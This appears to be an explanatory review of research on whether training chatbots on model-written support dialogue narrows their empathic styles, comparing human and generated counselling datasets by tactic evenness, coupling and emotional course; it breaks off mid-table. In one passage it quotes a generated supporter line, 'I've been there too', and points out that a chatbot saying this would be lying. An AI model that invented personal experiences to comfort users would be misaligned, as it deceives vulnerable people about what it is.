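# Does training on model-written social dialogue narrow the range of empathic styles?

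## Empathic styles, model-written dialogue and how range is measured

An empathic style is the mix and order of tactics a supporter uses with someone in distress, together with the tone and directness of the wording. A tactic is one supportive act that a reader can identify in the text, such as validating a feeling, asking a question, giving advice or sharing an experience. Chatbots now comfort and advise people too. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers increasingly train them on conversations written by earlier models, known as synthetic or model-written dialogue. Researchers disagree about whether this practice leaves chatbots with a single empathic style.

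Suppose someone writes to a friend, "They gave the promotion to Dana. I trained her. I feel like an idiot for even applying." One friend might reply, "That must really hurt, and it doesn't make you an idiot. Ask your manager what tipped it, once you've had a day or two." Another might only ask, "How did you find out? Was it the decision that got to you, or that it was Dana?" A third might say, "Same thing happened to me at my last job and I sulked for a month. I'm coming over with food." All three replies are good, and a supporter with range can give any of them. Someone who wants to think aloud will get most from the questions, while someone who hates being analysed will prefer the friend who brings food.

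An honest chatbot cannot offer some of the support a friend can, such as describing its own lost promotion or offering to bring dinner. When researchers count tactics, a shortage of shared experiences in a chatbot's replies may therefore be a sign of truthfulness.

### How developers build a chatbot

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with public weights and training data, describes the usual order of training stages: pretraining, a further round called midtraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

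In pretraining, the model processes a vast body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word. The result can continue a condolence letter or a flame war equally well. Supervised fine-tuning gives it a manner. Developers collect example exchanges, each with a context x and a good reply y, and adjust the model until those replies become more probable. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, fine-tuned two early dialogue models on support chats between people, and they write the quantity that training maximises as

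P(y | x) = ∏ P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

the product of each token's probability given everything before it. Nothing in the formula favours one empathic style. If four in ten example replies to a sad message open with a question, a model that fits the examples well will open with a question about four times in ten. Imitation hands on whatever range the examples had.

In preference tuning, a person or another model compares two replies to the same message and marks the better one, and training then raises the probability of that reply relative to the other. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on such methods, starts from a fine-tuned Olmo 3 model and trains it on about 209,000 of these pairs. Commercial developers use similar methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers.

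This stage can narrow a model even when its examples were varied. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives either of two replies with equal probability, and raters prefer one of them 60 percent of the time. In the idealised mathematics of direct preference optimisation, a widely used method, the tuned model favours that reply by a ratio of (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), where β is a setting that limits how far training may move the model from its starting point. The *GAW-PO* experiments set β to 0.1, which makes the ratio 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model would then give the preferred reply almost every time. Real training stops short of this ideal, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect but little about its size in any actual chatbot. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and a score rewards the better ones, can also narrow the model if the scoring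 favours one style.

### How model-written conversation enters training

The simplest way to train on model-written dialogue is to prompt one model to write both sides of many conversations, then fine-tune another model on them. Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) did this in *SODA*, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to generate about 1.5 million everyday conversations and training a chat model called COSMO on them. Smaller projects mix human and model-written dialogue. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) combines ESConv, the human support chats that Liu and colleagues collected, with ServeForEmo, a set of 3,700 dialogues. In ServeForEmo, GPT-4o wrote both the seeker's and the supporter's lines, while a LLaMA model selected the supporter's next strategy.

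Developers can also train a model on replies from another model, called a teacher. The questions may then come from people and only the answers from a machine. *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports that two well-known early open chatbots were trained this way, Alpaca on GPT-3.5's output and Vicuna on chats that users had posted on the site ShareGPT. A model can pick up its teacher's empathic style along with its facts, whether or not its developers intend it.

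Developers have the least control over web text. People post chatbot output on forums and blogs, and crawlers collect it with everything else. The Claude models of September 2026 have a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, so their web data very probably contains a good deal of chatbot output, even after filtering. Anthropic also lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among its sources. It doesn't give proportions or break the data down by type, so outsiders know that these models were trained on model-written text, but not how much of it shows one party consoling another.

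### Why developers generate supportive dialogue

Records of real conversations between a distressed person and a helper are scarce, partly because privacy law, chiefly the GDPR in the European Union and HIPAA in the United States, limits what their owners may release. In *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems*, Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025) catalogued 89 clinical datasets and found that owners often share them only on request or keep them private, and that they cover few languages and cultures well. Generated dialogue could broaden that coverage, or it could make the gaps harder to notice by adding many conversations in one register.

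For some years, researchers usually collected social dialogue by paying strangers to talk. For *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) hired 810 crowdworkers in the United States to write EmpatheticDialogues, which was published at a conference in 2019. In each conversation, one worker described a situation that matched one of 32 emotions, and another responded. The conversations averaged just over four messages, so the listener had about two turns, hardly enough to ask, understand and then advise.

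ESConv, from 2021, gave supporters more room and much more instruction. Liu and colleagues adapted a counselling textbook's model of helping into three stages (exploration, comforting and action) and eight support strategies (questions, paraphrasing, reflecting feelings, self-disclosure, reassurance, suggestions, information and other). Supporters took a tutorial, then had to choose a strategy before writing each message. Of 5,449 applicants, 425 passed. Of 2,472 raw conversations, 1,053 passed the quality checks, which included whether the seeker felt better afterwards. The public version has since grown to 1,300 chats, and *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) reports two or more strategies in 17.7 percent of that version's supporter turns.

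ESConv became the field's standard human reference, with 330 citations by June 2025 according to the review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026). Its supporters were paid crowdworkers who had all taken the same short course, and a filter removed many of the chats that went badly. The range of styles in ESConv is therefore that of coached crowdworkers in their more successful chats.

Cost explains much of the shift to model-written dialogue. *From Personas to Talks* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists high cost, privacy, uneven quality and invented problems among the drawbacks of the older methods. (ESConv does fairly well on the last point, since about three quarters of its conversations concerned something the seeker was going through at the time.) Generation was much cheaper. SODA cost about two cents a dialogue, and Zheng and colleagues paid OpenAI about $210 to generate ExTES, their set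 of 11,177 support conversations, not counting the cost of human review.

They prepared 87 seed dialogues by hand from existing datasets and web pages, then had ChatGPT write about a thousand more by playing both parties. They replaced the seeds with these new dialogues for the next round, so after the first round the examples that guided the model were mostly its own. Reviewers corrected errors along the way, and fewer than one in ten dialogues needed changes.

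Later projects aimed for more realism. *CACTUS* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write counselling sessions in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps clients examine and revise unhelpful thoughts. *SocialSim* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) started from real requests for help on a Chinese question-and-answer service, turned each into a detailed persona, and had GPT-4 reason about the seeker's situation before writing the supporter's lines. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, by late 2026, such dialogues also served as simulated patients for trainee counsellors and as test material for chatbots.

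| Dataset | Who wrote the dialogue | Conversations | What its makers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues (Rashkin and colleagues) | US crowdworkers | 24,850 | 32 emotions |
| ESConv (Liu and colleagues) | Crowdworkers, with trained supporters | 1,053, later 1,300 | 5 problem types, 8 strategies |
| SODA (Kim and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 1,486,896 | Everyday events from a knowledge graph |
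| ExTES (Zheng and colleagues) | ChatGPT, from 87 seeds | 11,177 | 36 scenarios, 16 strategies |
| CACTUS (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 31,577 | Client personas and attitudes |
| SSConv (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 3,229 | Personas across 102 subtopics |

### What the makers claimed about variety

The makers of these sets did not overlook variety. Several of them advertised it, and some of the evidence is decent.

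Because a model without guidance writes dull conversations, Kim and colleagues began each SODA dialogue with a fact from a graph of social common sense, for example that a person who moves closer to a goal first had to take a step towards it. A template turned the fact into a sentence, and GPT-3.5 expanded the sentence into a short story and then wrote a conversation that fitted the story. SODA scored 68.0 on MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity based on how long a text can run before too many words repeat, compared with 64.2 for EmpatheticDialogues and 43.6 for PersonaChat, another crowdsourced set. Emotions were also more evenly spread in SODA. Its most common emotion label, curiosity, covered 13 percent of utterances, while admiration covered 20 percent in DailyDialog, a set of conversations from websites for learners of English.

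In a side experiment, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for conversations without giving it a story. Lexical diversity fell to 63.1, slightly below that of the crowdworkers' conversations in EmpatheticDialogues, so the extra variety in the story-based conversations came from the stories. The researchers also say that their choice of model probably affects the types of dialogue they got.

The human-written dialogue was not a demanding baseline for variety. In EmpatheticDialogues, the listeners' three most common content words are "sorry", "oh" and "hear" for both sadness and devastation, and "that's" is in the top three for 26 of the 32 emotions. Some words recur in any large body of English, so this proves little about style, but it does count against assuming that crowdworkers' text is naturally varied.

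Claims about the range of the later sets rest largely on counts of topics and labels. Zheng and colleagues cite 36 scenarios and 16 strategies in ExTES, compared with five and eight in ESConv, and Chen and colleagues cite 102 subtopics in their set. But a supporter could discuss all 102 subtopics in the same style. The ExTES strategies include emotional validation, affirmation and offering hope, but not self-disclosure. Chen and colleagues found relatively little self-disclosure in their own set, which they link to the lack of a personal background in a model playing the supporter.

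Before generating the CACTUS dialogues, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a group of psychological experts 150 negative thoughts and asked which therapeutic technique suited each. GPT-4o chose evidence-based questioning in almost half of all cases, while the experts spread their choices more evenly. The simulated clients were also too agreeable and always willing to try things. To counter both problems, CACTUS required the model to pick three techniques and plan the session, and gave clients positive, neutral or negative attitudes. Wu and colleagues found something similar for seekers. Personality scores clustered in conversations that models wrote without a predefined persona and covered a wider area in those with personas. Both results suggest that a model's defaults are narrow and that instructions can widen them, but neither shows how a supporter's tactics vary from one conversation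 to the next.

High ratings don't show that a dataset has a wide range of empathic styles. Human judges gave SSConv 2.79 out of 3 for helpfulness and ESConv 2.16, but they scored one dialogue at a time. A judge can't tell from one excellent dialogue whether three thousand others follow the same plan.

### Words, meaning and tactics

Researchers measure diversity at three levels, and the levels can come apart. Consider two more answers to the person who lost out to Dana:

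- "That sounds painful. You trained Dana, and now she has the job you wanted. Perhaps ask for feedback next week."
- "Anyone would be hurt. Months of teaching a colleague, only to see them promoted over your head. Maybe request a short meeting with management soon."

They have no word in common. Yet both validate the feeling, then paraphrase the story, then advise, in that order.

Lexical diversity depends only on the words used, and this pair would score well on a measure such as MTLD. Semantic diversity is how far apart texts are in meaning. To measure it, a program converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. A common measure of distance between two vectors u and v is 1 − (u·v)/(|u||v|), which is zero when they point the same way, and researchers average it over many pairs. The two replies about Dana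 should be close together on this measure. A reply to someone else might read, "Losing a dog after twelve years is awful. It sounds as if the house has gone silent. Some people find it helps to put together an album." Its meaning is far from that of a reply about a missed promotion, but it follows the same plan of validating, paraphrasing and advising. A dataset with many topics will therefore score well on semantic distance even if all its replies follow that plan.

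Tactic diversity is how evenly a supporter uses the available tactics and how readily they switch between them. To measure it, someone has to label the tactic used in each turn. ESConv's supporters labelled their own turns, and *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (2020) derives a set of labels from listeners' responses in EmpatheticDialogues. Newer studies often use a language model to do the labelling.

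Shannon entropy is a standard measure of evenness: H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of labels that fall on tactic k. H is zero for a supporter with one tactic and reaches 3 bits when eight tactics take equal shares. The shares that Liu and colleagues report for ESConv, from 21 percent for questions down to 6 percent for paraphrasing, give 2.86 bits. Those that Zheng and colleagues report for ExTES, which was generated with ChatGPT, give 3.53 bits, but its sixteen labels allow a maximum of 4 bits. Relative to the maximum, ESConv is more even, at 95 percent to ExTES's 88. This comparison is still unreliable, because ExTES has separate labels for emotional validation, empathetic statements and affirmation, and splitting one tactic into three raises the entropy even when the dialogue is unchanged. A fair test would apply one list of labels to both sets.

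Evenness also doesn't measure the order of tactics. A supporter who always asks a question, then comforts, then advises uses the three tactics equally but is completely predictable, so researchers also look at sequences. Chen and colleagues found that the most common path through SSConv was a question, another question, a reflection of feelings, a suggestion and a reassurance. They took this as good practice because it follows the stages in the ESConv tutorial. It could just as well mean that the conversations follow a template. To tell which, researchers would need to count how many conversations take a different path.

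### Four separate claims

People who worry that model-written dialogue is making chatbots' kindness uniform are making four claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim, about the data, is that generated dialogues contain a smaller range of tactics than human ones. Testing it requires generated and human dialogues with similar topics, similar lengths and the same labels, and the human dialogues must give speakers enough room to show their range. Listeners with only two turns, as in EmpatheticDialogues, will look limited in almost any comparison. ESConv is a better match, though its supporters were taught which moves to make.

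To find out whether chatbots' replies are narrow, researchers have to look at what current systems write to people in distress, regardless of what they were trained on. The replies could be uniform even if every generated dataset were rich, because preference tuning can turn a slightly preferred style into the only one a model uses. A model trained on some narrow data could also give varied replies if the rest of its data is broad or the user asks for something else.

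The claim that narrow training data causes narrow replies is the hardest to establish. A commercial chatbot's replies reflect every stage of its training and its developer's instructions about safety and tone, so uniform replies from a chatbot trained partly on model-written text are weak evidence that the text caused the uniformity. Isolating the cause requires an experiment that keeps the starting model and the amount of data fixed and changes only who wrote the dialogues. Model collapse, the loss of variety or quality when models train on earlier models' output, is a possible mechanism, but much of the pressure toward uniform replies could come from raters' preferences.

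A uniform style might be harmless if the style is a good one, and most people see only the replies to their own messages, so they may never notice that everyone gets the same treatment. Any harm would fall mainly on users whom the standard reply does not suit, such as those who find talk of feelings intrusive or expect the kind of direct advice an elder would give. Average satisfaction scores can stay high while these users are badly served. To show harm, a study has to compare outcomes between different kinds of users and follow at least some of them past the first pleasant exchange.

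## Ten counselling datasets compared: human and model-written

Gong and colleagues used a large-scale count of tactics from a fixed list to check whether generated support is narrower than human support. They applied the same labels to ten sets of counselling dialogue in English and Mandarin, then compared the counsellors' tactics and how the patients' emotions changed.

### The datasets and the labels

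ESConv is the only one of the ten in which real people talked freely on both sides. Two others, which the researchers call semi-real, have human counsellors. AnnoMI contains 133 transcripts of training videos in which people act out motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons for changing a habit. PsyDial contains 2,382 Chinese sessions whose counsellor turns come from a real online service. A language model polished the counsellors' wording, and GPT-4o rewrote everything the clients said.

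Models wrote both sides of the remaining seven. Four of these already existed:

- CACTUS, from which the researchers drew a sample of 2,173 dialogues.
- PsychEval, for which GPT-5 wrote 2,798 Chinese sessions from published case reports.
- SimPsyDial, in which one copy of GPT-4 played the patient and another the counsellor, 1,000 times over.
- PsyChain, with 1,047 dialogues from a chain of cooperating agents.

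The researchers generated the other 2,050 conversations using GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all well behind the best models of late 2026. In the Zero-shot set, one model wrote each conversation in a single pass. In the Dual Agent set, two models took turns in the two roles. The Baseline set contains early runs of both kinds, with no instructions about topic or length.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap recent model, then labelled every turn with one of 38 emotions and also labelled each counsellor turn with one of ESConv's eight strategies. The researchers used the emotion labels to derive a distress score between 0 and 1 for each patient turn. To check the emotion labels, they had two other models label 705 patient turns from ESConv. Any two of the three models chose the same emotion 65 to 70 percent of the time, and their distress scores correlated at 0.81 or better. That is decent agreement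 for a list of 38 emotions, but the check did not cover the counsellors' strategies.

Labelling each turn with only one tactic is also a simplification, because some supporter turns combine several. For example, a reply that validates a feeling and then asks a question gets only one of those two labels.

### Which tactics the counsellors used

The table gives each tactic's share of counsellor turns, in percent. "Affirmation" includes reassurance, and "other" covers greetings, small talk and practical arrangements. The last column gives evenness, calculated from the shares.

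| Dataset | Questions | Affirmation | Reflecting feelings | Paraphrasing | Suggestions | Information | Self-disclosure | Other | Evenness (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (human) | 23.8 | 20.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 14.5 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 20.0 | 0.89 |
| PsyDial (human counsellors) | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 0.87 |
| AnnoMI (human, performed) | 20.6 | 17.2 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 40.9 | 0.77 |
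| Baseline, single pass | 17.3 | 43.8 | 2.6 | 8.6 | 17.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.78 |
| CACTUS | 26.2 | 25.2 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| Zero-shot | 14.1 | 50.1 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 0.73 |
| SimPsyDial | 17.6 | 17.1 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 49.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.69 |
| PsyChain | 7.4 | 23.8 | 4.1 | 14.6 | 47.4 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| Baseline, two agents | 8.8 | 44.4 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 33.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.66 |
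| Dual Agent | 4.7 | 47.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 38.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.58 |
| PsychEval | 47.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 46.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.47 |

Evenness is the Shannon entropy H of the shares, with natural logarithms, as a fraction of its maximum for eight tactics:

J = H / ln 8.

In ESConv, questions contribute −0.238 × ln 0.238, or 0.34. Affirmation and "other" add 0.32 each, suggestions 0.28, self-disclosure 0.25, and the three small categories about 0.11 each. The total is roughly 1.85, and dividing it by ln 8 (2.08) gives a J of 0.89. In the Dual Agent set, affirmation and suggestions alone contribute 0.72 of a total of 1.20, so J is 0.58.

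No tactic makes up more than 24 percent of turns in ESConv, and the two most common categories together make up 44 percent. In the model-written sets, the two most common make up between 59 percent (CACTUS) and 94 percent (PsychEval). Self-disclosure makes up 11.9 percent of ESConv turns and at most 2.5 percent in any model-written set.

These evenness scores are approximate. The original ESConv chats score 0.95 using the supporters' own labels, while the enlarged set scores 0.89 using GPT-5.6 Luna's labels. The added chats may account for some of that difference, but a change of labeller could plausibly shift evenness by several hundredths. That is far too little to explain the gap between ESConv and Dual Agent, but it could explain the gap between AnnoMI and the single-pass Baseline, where the human set has the lower score.

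Evenness also treats each dataset as one big pool. ESConv's pool mixes the habits of 425 supporters, some of whom may have relied on two or three favourite tactics, while one to three models wrote each of the researchers' own sets. For a developer choosing training data, the pool is the right thing to measure, since a model trained on it can learn from all 425 people. It would be a mistake to conclude from J that the typical ESConv supporter has more range than GPT-4o. (*HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support, does find that humans use tactics more evenly than four families of chatbots do in their live replies.)

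### The part that prompts play

The model-written sets concentrate on different tactics, and much of this is due to their prompts. PsychEval's counsellors were prompted to ask frequent Socratic questions, which lead patients to examine their own beliefs, and to set homework at the end of each session. Their turns are mostly questions and suggestions. SimPsyDial's counsellor was instructed to hold back empathy, paraphrasing and affirmation in the early stage, and almost half its turns are suggestions. Gong and colleagues asked their own counsellors to validate feelings, and affirmation was the most common tactic in all of their sets. The Dual Agent prompt also ruled out personal stories, which explains the complete lack of self-disclosure in that set.

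Changing the prompt may not always bring back a tactic that another prompt suppressed. The Dual Agent counsellor's instructions also included asking small follow-up questions and avoiding early advice, yet only 4.7 percent of its turns count as questions and 38.2 percent are suggestions. The one-label rule probably hides some questions that came at the end of a validating reply, but it can't easily account for that much advice.

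### Peer support and professional counselling

ESConv is hard to compare fairly with some of these sets because its supporters were peers, who talk about themselves. Professional norms discourage counsellors from doing so, and every other set in the comparison follows those norms. CACTUS, for example, imitates cognitive behavioural therapy, in which it would be odd for a therapist to spend one turn in eight on personal anecdotes. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that differences in self-disclosure and small talk partly reflect the supporter's role.

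A second study by several of the same researchers shows how much role can matter. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, examined 2,478 conversations between volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service, and Black texters who were grieving. Affirmation made up 37.4 percent of the volunteers' turns, questions 24.3 percent and self-disclosure 0.6 percent. Some of the model-written sets contain more self-disclosure than that, so a shortage of personal stories is not evidence that a model wrote the dialogue.

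Role doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The crisis volunteers reach an evenness of 0.81, higher than any model-written set in the table. PsyDial's professional counsellors hardly ever disclosed anything about themselves, yet they reach 0.87, almost level with ESConv. SimPsyDial is a fairly close model-written counterpart to PsyDial. Both are in Chinese, and their patients draw on posts from the same public collection of requests for help. The human counsellors in PsyDial gave suggestions in 8.6 percent of their turns, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4 in SimPsyDial. The match is imperfect because the PsyDial sessions are about three times as long, which leaves more room to explore a problem before advising on it.

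Another way to allow for role is to leave out the two categories it affects most, self-disclosure and "other", and recompute evenness for the remaining six tactics, dividing by ln 6. The human counsellors then score 0.82 for the crisis line, 0.83 for ESConv, 0.84 for AnnoMI and 0.88 for PsyDial. The model-written sets range from 0.50 for PsychEval to 0.79 for CACTUS and the single-pass Baseline. All four groups of human counsellors therefore score higher than every model-written set, including those in AnnoMI, which scored low in the table because 41 percent of its turns fell under "other".

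The adjustment also greatly shrinks the difference in some cases. CACTUS trails ESConv by 0.16 on eight tactics but by less than 0.05 on six. Most of its apparent narrowness came from a lack of chat and personal stories, which would have been inappropriate from its therapists. The Dual Agent set barely changes, at 0.59. So the evidence for narrower tactics is good for model-written dialogue as a group, strong for particular sets, and weak for CACTUS, one of the most carefully planned sets.

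### Whether patients respond to the counsellor

A counsellor could use all eight tactics equally and still pick them at random, so Gong and colleagues also measured what they call coupling, which is how much the counsellor's turn helps to predict the patient's next state. For example, coupling is zero if very upset patients calm down equally often whatever the counsellor does, and positive if they calm down more often after a suggestion than after a question.

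The researchers expressed this as conditional mutual information, in bits:

I(X; Y′ | Y) = Σ p(x, y, y′) log₂ [ p(y′ | x, y) / p(y′ | y) ].

Y is the patient's current distress (low, medium or high), X is the counsellor's tactic, and Y′ is the patient's distress one turn later. The fraction compares a prediction of Y′ that uses the tactic with one that doesn't. When the two predictions always agree, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

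Small samples inflate this figure by chance. To correct for that, the researchers shuffled counsellor turns among moments when patients were equally distressed, recomputed the coupling and subtracted the average of the shuffled values. Timing can also inflate the figure, since counsellors tend to give advice late in a session and patients tend to cheer up late, whether or not the advice helped. In the stricter version, the researchers therefore swapped only turns from the same fifth of a conversation.

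After these corrections, ESConv's coupling was 0.039 bits. The maximum possible with three levels of distress is about 1.58 bits, so even between people the tactic predicts very little about what the patient will feel next. Coupling was 0.0035 bits in the Dual Agent set, less than a tenth of the human figure, and 0.014 in Zero-shot. CACTUS, at 0.040, and PsychEval, at 0.034, did not differ reliably from ESConv. Gong and colleagues attribute this similarity to the fact that a single model wrote both sides of the CACTUS and PsychEval dialogues from a plan, so it could have the patient feel better at the point where the technique was supposed to work.

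They repeated the calculation using the emotion of the counsellor's turn instead of the tactic. On that measure, every model-written set scored reliably below ESConv's 0.019 bits, and the highest, CACTUS, reached about half that.

Low coupling may be due to the patient rather than the counsellor. The simulated patients in the Dual Agent set were instructed to doubt suggestions, avoid jumping to solutions and stay with the emotion. A patient who follows them closely will be hard to console whatever the counsellor tries. The same caveat applies to the finding that distress fell after 45 percent of affirmations in ESConv and 37 percent in Dual Agent. Whatever the cause, a model trained on these dialogues would have few examples in which the choice of tactic made a visible difference.

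Labels also don't measure how well a tactic fits the person. In *EMPATH*, Gong and colleagues compare two exchanges that are both labelled as giving information. The human volunteer told a bereaved parent about an online community for people who had lost a child. The model-written volunteer listed a crisis hotline and the emergency room to someone who then replied that things were unlikely to get that bad.

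### Recovery and the variety of its course

In ESConv, 95 percent of conversations begin with the patient in a negative state and 67 percent end in a positive one. On average, the first clearly positive turn comes 56 percent of the way through. Only about half of the turns after that point are positive, so patients often slip back even in conversations that end well.

Some model-written sets are more cheerful, with positive endings in 88 percent of PsyChain conversations and 84 percent of SimPsyDial conversations. But only 7 percent of the researchers' Baseline two-agent conversations and 20 percent of their Dual Agent ones end positively. Those agents often continued past a conversation's natural end until a limit stopped them. PsychEval has the most changeable patients, more so than ESConv, because its prompt specified emotions that go up and down.

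To measure variety, the researchers plotted each patient's distress as a curve and calculated the average distance between pairs of curves within each dataset. ESConv had the highest average, 1.08. SimPsyDial was close at 1.01, and the two-agent Baseline was lowest at 0.58. They also sorted all the curves into five typical shapes. ESConv's conversations were spread over all five, with 30 percent in the most common one, early resolution. In the two-agent Baseline, 93 percent of conversations had the same shape, high distress that never resolved. The crisis-line conversations in *EMPATH* were spread more evenly than ESConv's, with 19 to 22 percent in each of five shapes.

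These curves describe patients, so they bear on empathic style only indirectly. A supporter model trained on one kind of emotional course has little chance to learn how to respond to another. The curves also show that counting labels can give a misleading picture of variety. Gong and colleagues found that conversations in the Baseline set varied a fair amount in their mix of tactics and emotions, even though their emotional course was the least varied of all the sets.

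Within the Zero-shot set, specifying the topic and changing the target length also had little effect on the patient's emotional course, while the choice of model had a large one. GPT-4o's patients started out less distressed and improved about twice as much as those written by the other models. A developer who wants variety may therefore gain more from adding a second model than from adding fifty more topics.

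### Asking the generator for a better mix

Gong and colleagues tried prompting for more variety. They had GPT-4o write 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with extra instructions for the counsellor. These were to mix six named tactics, choosing whichever best fitted the moment, and not to fall back on validation every time.

Evenness went from 0.62 to 0.64. The share of the two leading tactics, affirmation and suggestions, went from 79.8 to 78.5 percent. (The paper sets this beside a figure of 34.6 percent for ESConv, which appears to be the share of the same two tactics there. ESConv's own two largest categories add up to 43.8 percent. The difference is large by either comparison.)

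The test put the prompt at a slight disadvantage. Its list of six left out self-disclosure and greetings, so a counsellor who used only those six could have scored at most ln 6 / ln 8, or 0.86, which is below ESConv's 0.89. The new passage also came straight after an existing instruction to validate the patient's feelings. But GPT-4o scored so far below 0.86 that neither point is enough to explain its result.

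Newer models did a little better, as the paper's appendix shows:

| Model | Evenness, original prompt | Evenness, prompt asking for variety | Share of top two tactics, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.64 | 79.8% → 78.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.73 | 0.72 | 66.6% → 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 75.3% → 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.71 | 71.9% → 68.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol all start from a more even mix than GPT-4o. Gemini closed a quarter of its distance from ESConv and Claude about a sixth, which the researchers count as partial improvement. GPT-6.1 Sol didn't improve. With 100 conversations on each side, changes of a few hundredths deserve little weight, but none of the four models, which come from three companies, got close to 0.86.

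Prompts had more success with the timing of recovery. When the researchers told GPT-4o that patients should improve gradually and only for a reason, the first positive turn moved from 0.26 to 0.38 of the way through, and positive endings rose from 53 to 58 percent. Both changes brought the dialogues closer to ESConv. Prompting also reduced the share of improvement that fell in the last fifth of the conversation for all three newer models, but GPT-6.1 Sol's first positive turn moved from 0.59 to 0.43, overshooting the human figure. Coupling stayed far below ESConv's in every model. The researchers conclude that a prompt can set the overall shape of a conversation much more easily than it can make one turn respond to another.

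### A generated set that came closer to ESConv

Chen and colleagues report a more favourable result for SSConv. They divided each conversation into four equal stages, plotted the tactics used in each, and judged that the trends "align closely" with those in ESConv. They also note that SSConv contains more questions, suggestions and information than ESConv. Their chart gives no numerical values, so readers cannot calculate an evenness score to compare with those of the other datasets.

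Chen and colleagues did more than ask GPT-4 for variety. They gave it an ESConv conversation as an example each time it wrote a new one. Before writing each of the supporter's lines, it had to name a tactic and give a reason for it, and the prompt required it to use every available tactic at least once in the conversation. People then checked the results for problems, including too much reliance on a single tactic. Any of these steps might have made the difference. Choosing the tactic before writing the line seems a promising candidate, because it requires a specific decision each time rather than a general aim of balance, but the study did not test how each step affected the mix.

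Their labels also came from the generator, whereas Gong and colleagues used an outside model to label the dialogues. In one sample conversation, GPT-4 outputs a statement that it will reflect the seeker's feelings, reflects them in one sentence, and then asks what happened. An outside labeller might well have labelled that turn a question.

The same conversation shows a problem that requiring every tactic can cause. The seeker has upset someone by speaking too bluntly, and the GPT-4 supporter answers, "I've been there too, so I understand how you feel." When tactics are counted, this line counts in the dialogue's favor as self-disclosure. It is harmless between two imaginary people, but a chatbot that learned it from such data and said it to a real person would be lying.

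### Vocabulary and emotional range

Model-written dialogue can look richer in vocabulary than human dialogue, as SODA did beside EmpatheticDialogues. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) compares HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts, with 240 generated conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a person with a detailed profile from a US health survey and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. The study was mainly about privacy, but it also measured lexical diversity with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The generated conversation had the higher ratio in about four out of five pairings with a real one.

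The ratio is known to fall as a text gets longer and words recur, so a difference in length could produce part of the gap. Wang and colleagues measured only the patient's side, so their result isn't direct evidence about the range of a supporter's style.

On other measures, the same simulated patients appear more uniform than the real ones. They repeated more of their own words from one turn to the next. Wang and colleagues also scored the emotion in every turn by how pleasant, how agitated and how much in control it sounded, and the real patients varied much more on all three scales within a conversation. On agitation, the real patient varied more in roughly 96 percent of pairings.

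*Feel the Difference?* (2025) compares real and generated sessions within cognitive behavioural therapy, so it avoids the mismatch between peers and professionals. The model-written dialogues were again more emotionally uniform. But the generated counsellors came fairly close to real ones in emotional tone on most measures, which suggests that much of the uniformity comes from the generated patients. A counsellor can sound professional and still give advice in every second turn, so similar tone doesn't imply similar tactics.

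## The shared template in chatbots' replies to distress

A narrow range of empathic styles in training dialogues matters to users only if the replies they get from chatbots are narrow too. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, examined more than 4,500 replies to people in distress. Most replies from six chatbots fitted a single template, while most replies from people did not.

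### Ten tactics and two sets of replies

The researchers started from earlier work on empathy and social support, and three raters then revised the list of tactics while labelling real replies. The final list has ten tactics. The examples below are possible replies to the person who lost the promotion to Dana.

| Tactic | What the supporter does | Example | Letter in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
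| Emotional expression | Voices a reaction of their own | "I'm so sorry." | X |
| Validation | Treats the feeling as normal or justified | "Anyone would be hurt." | V |
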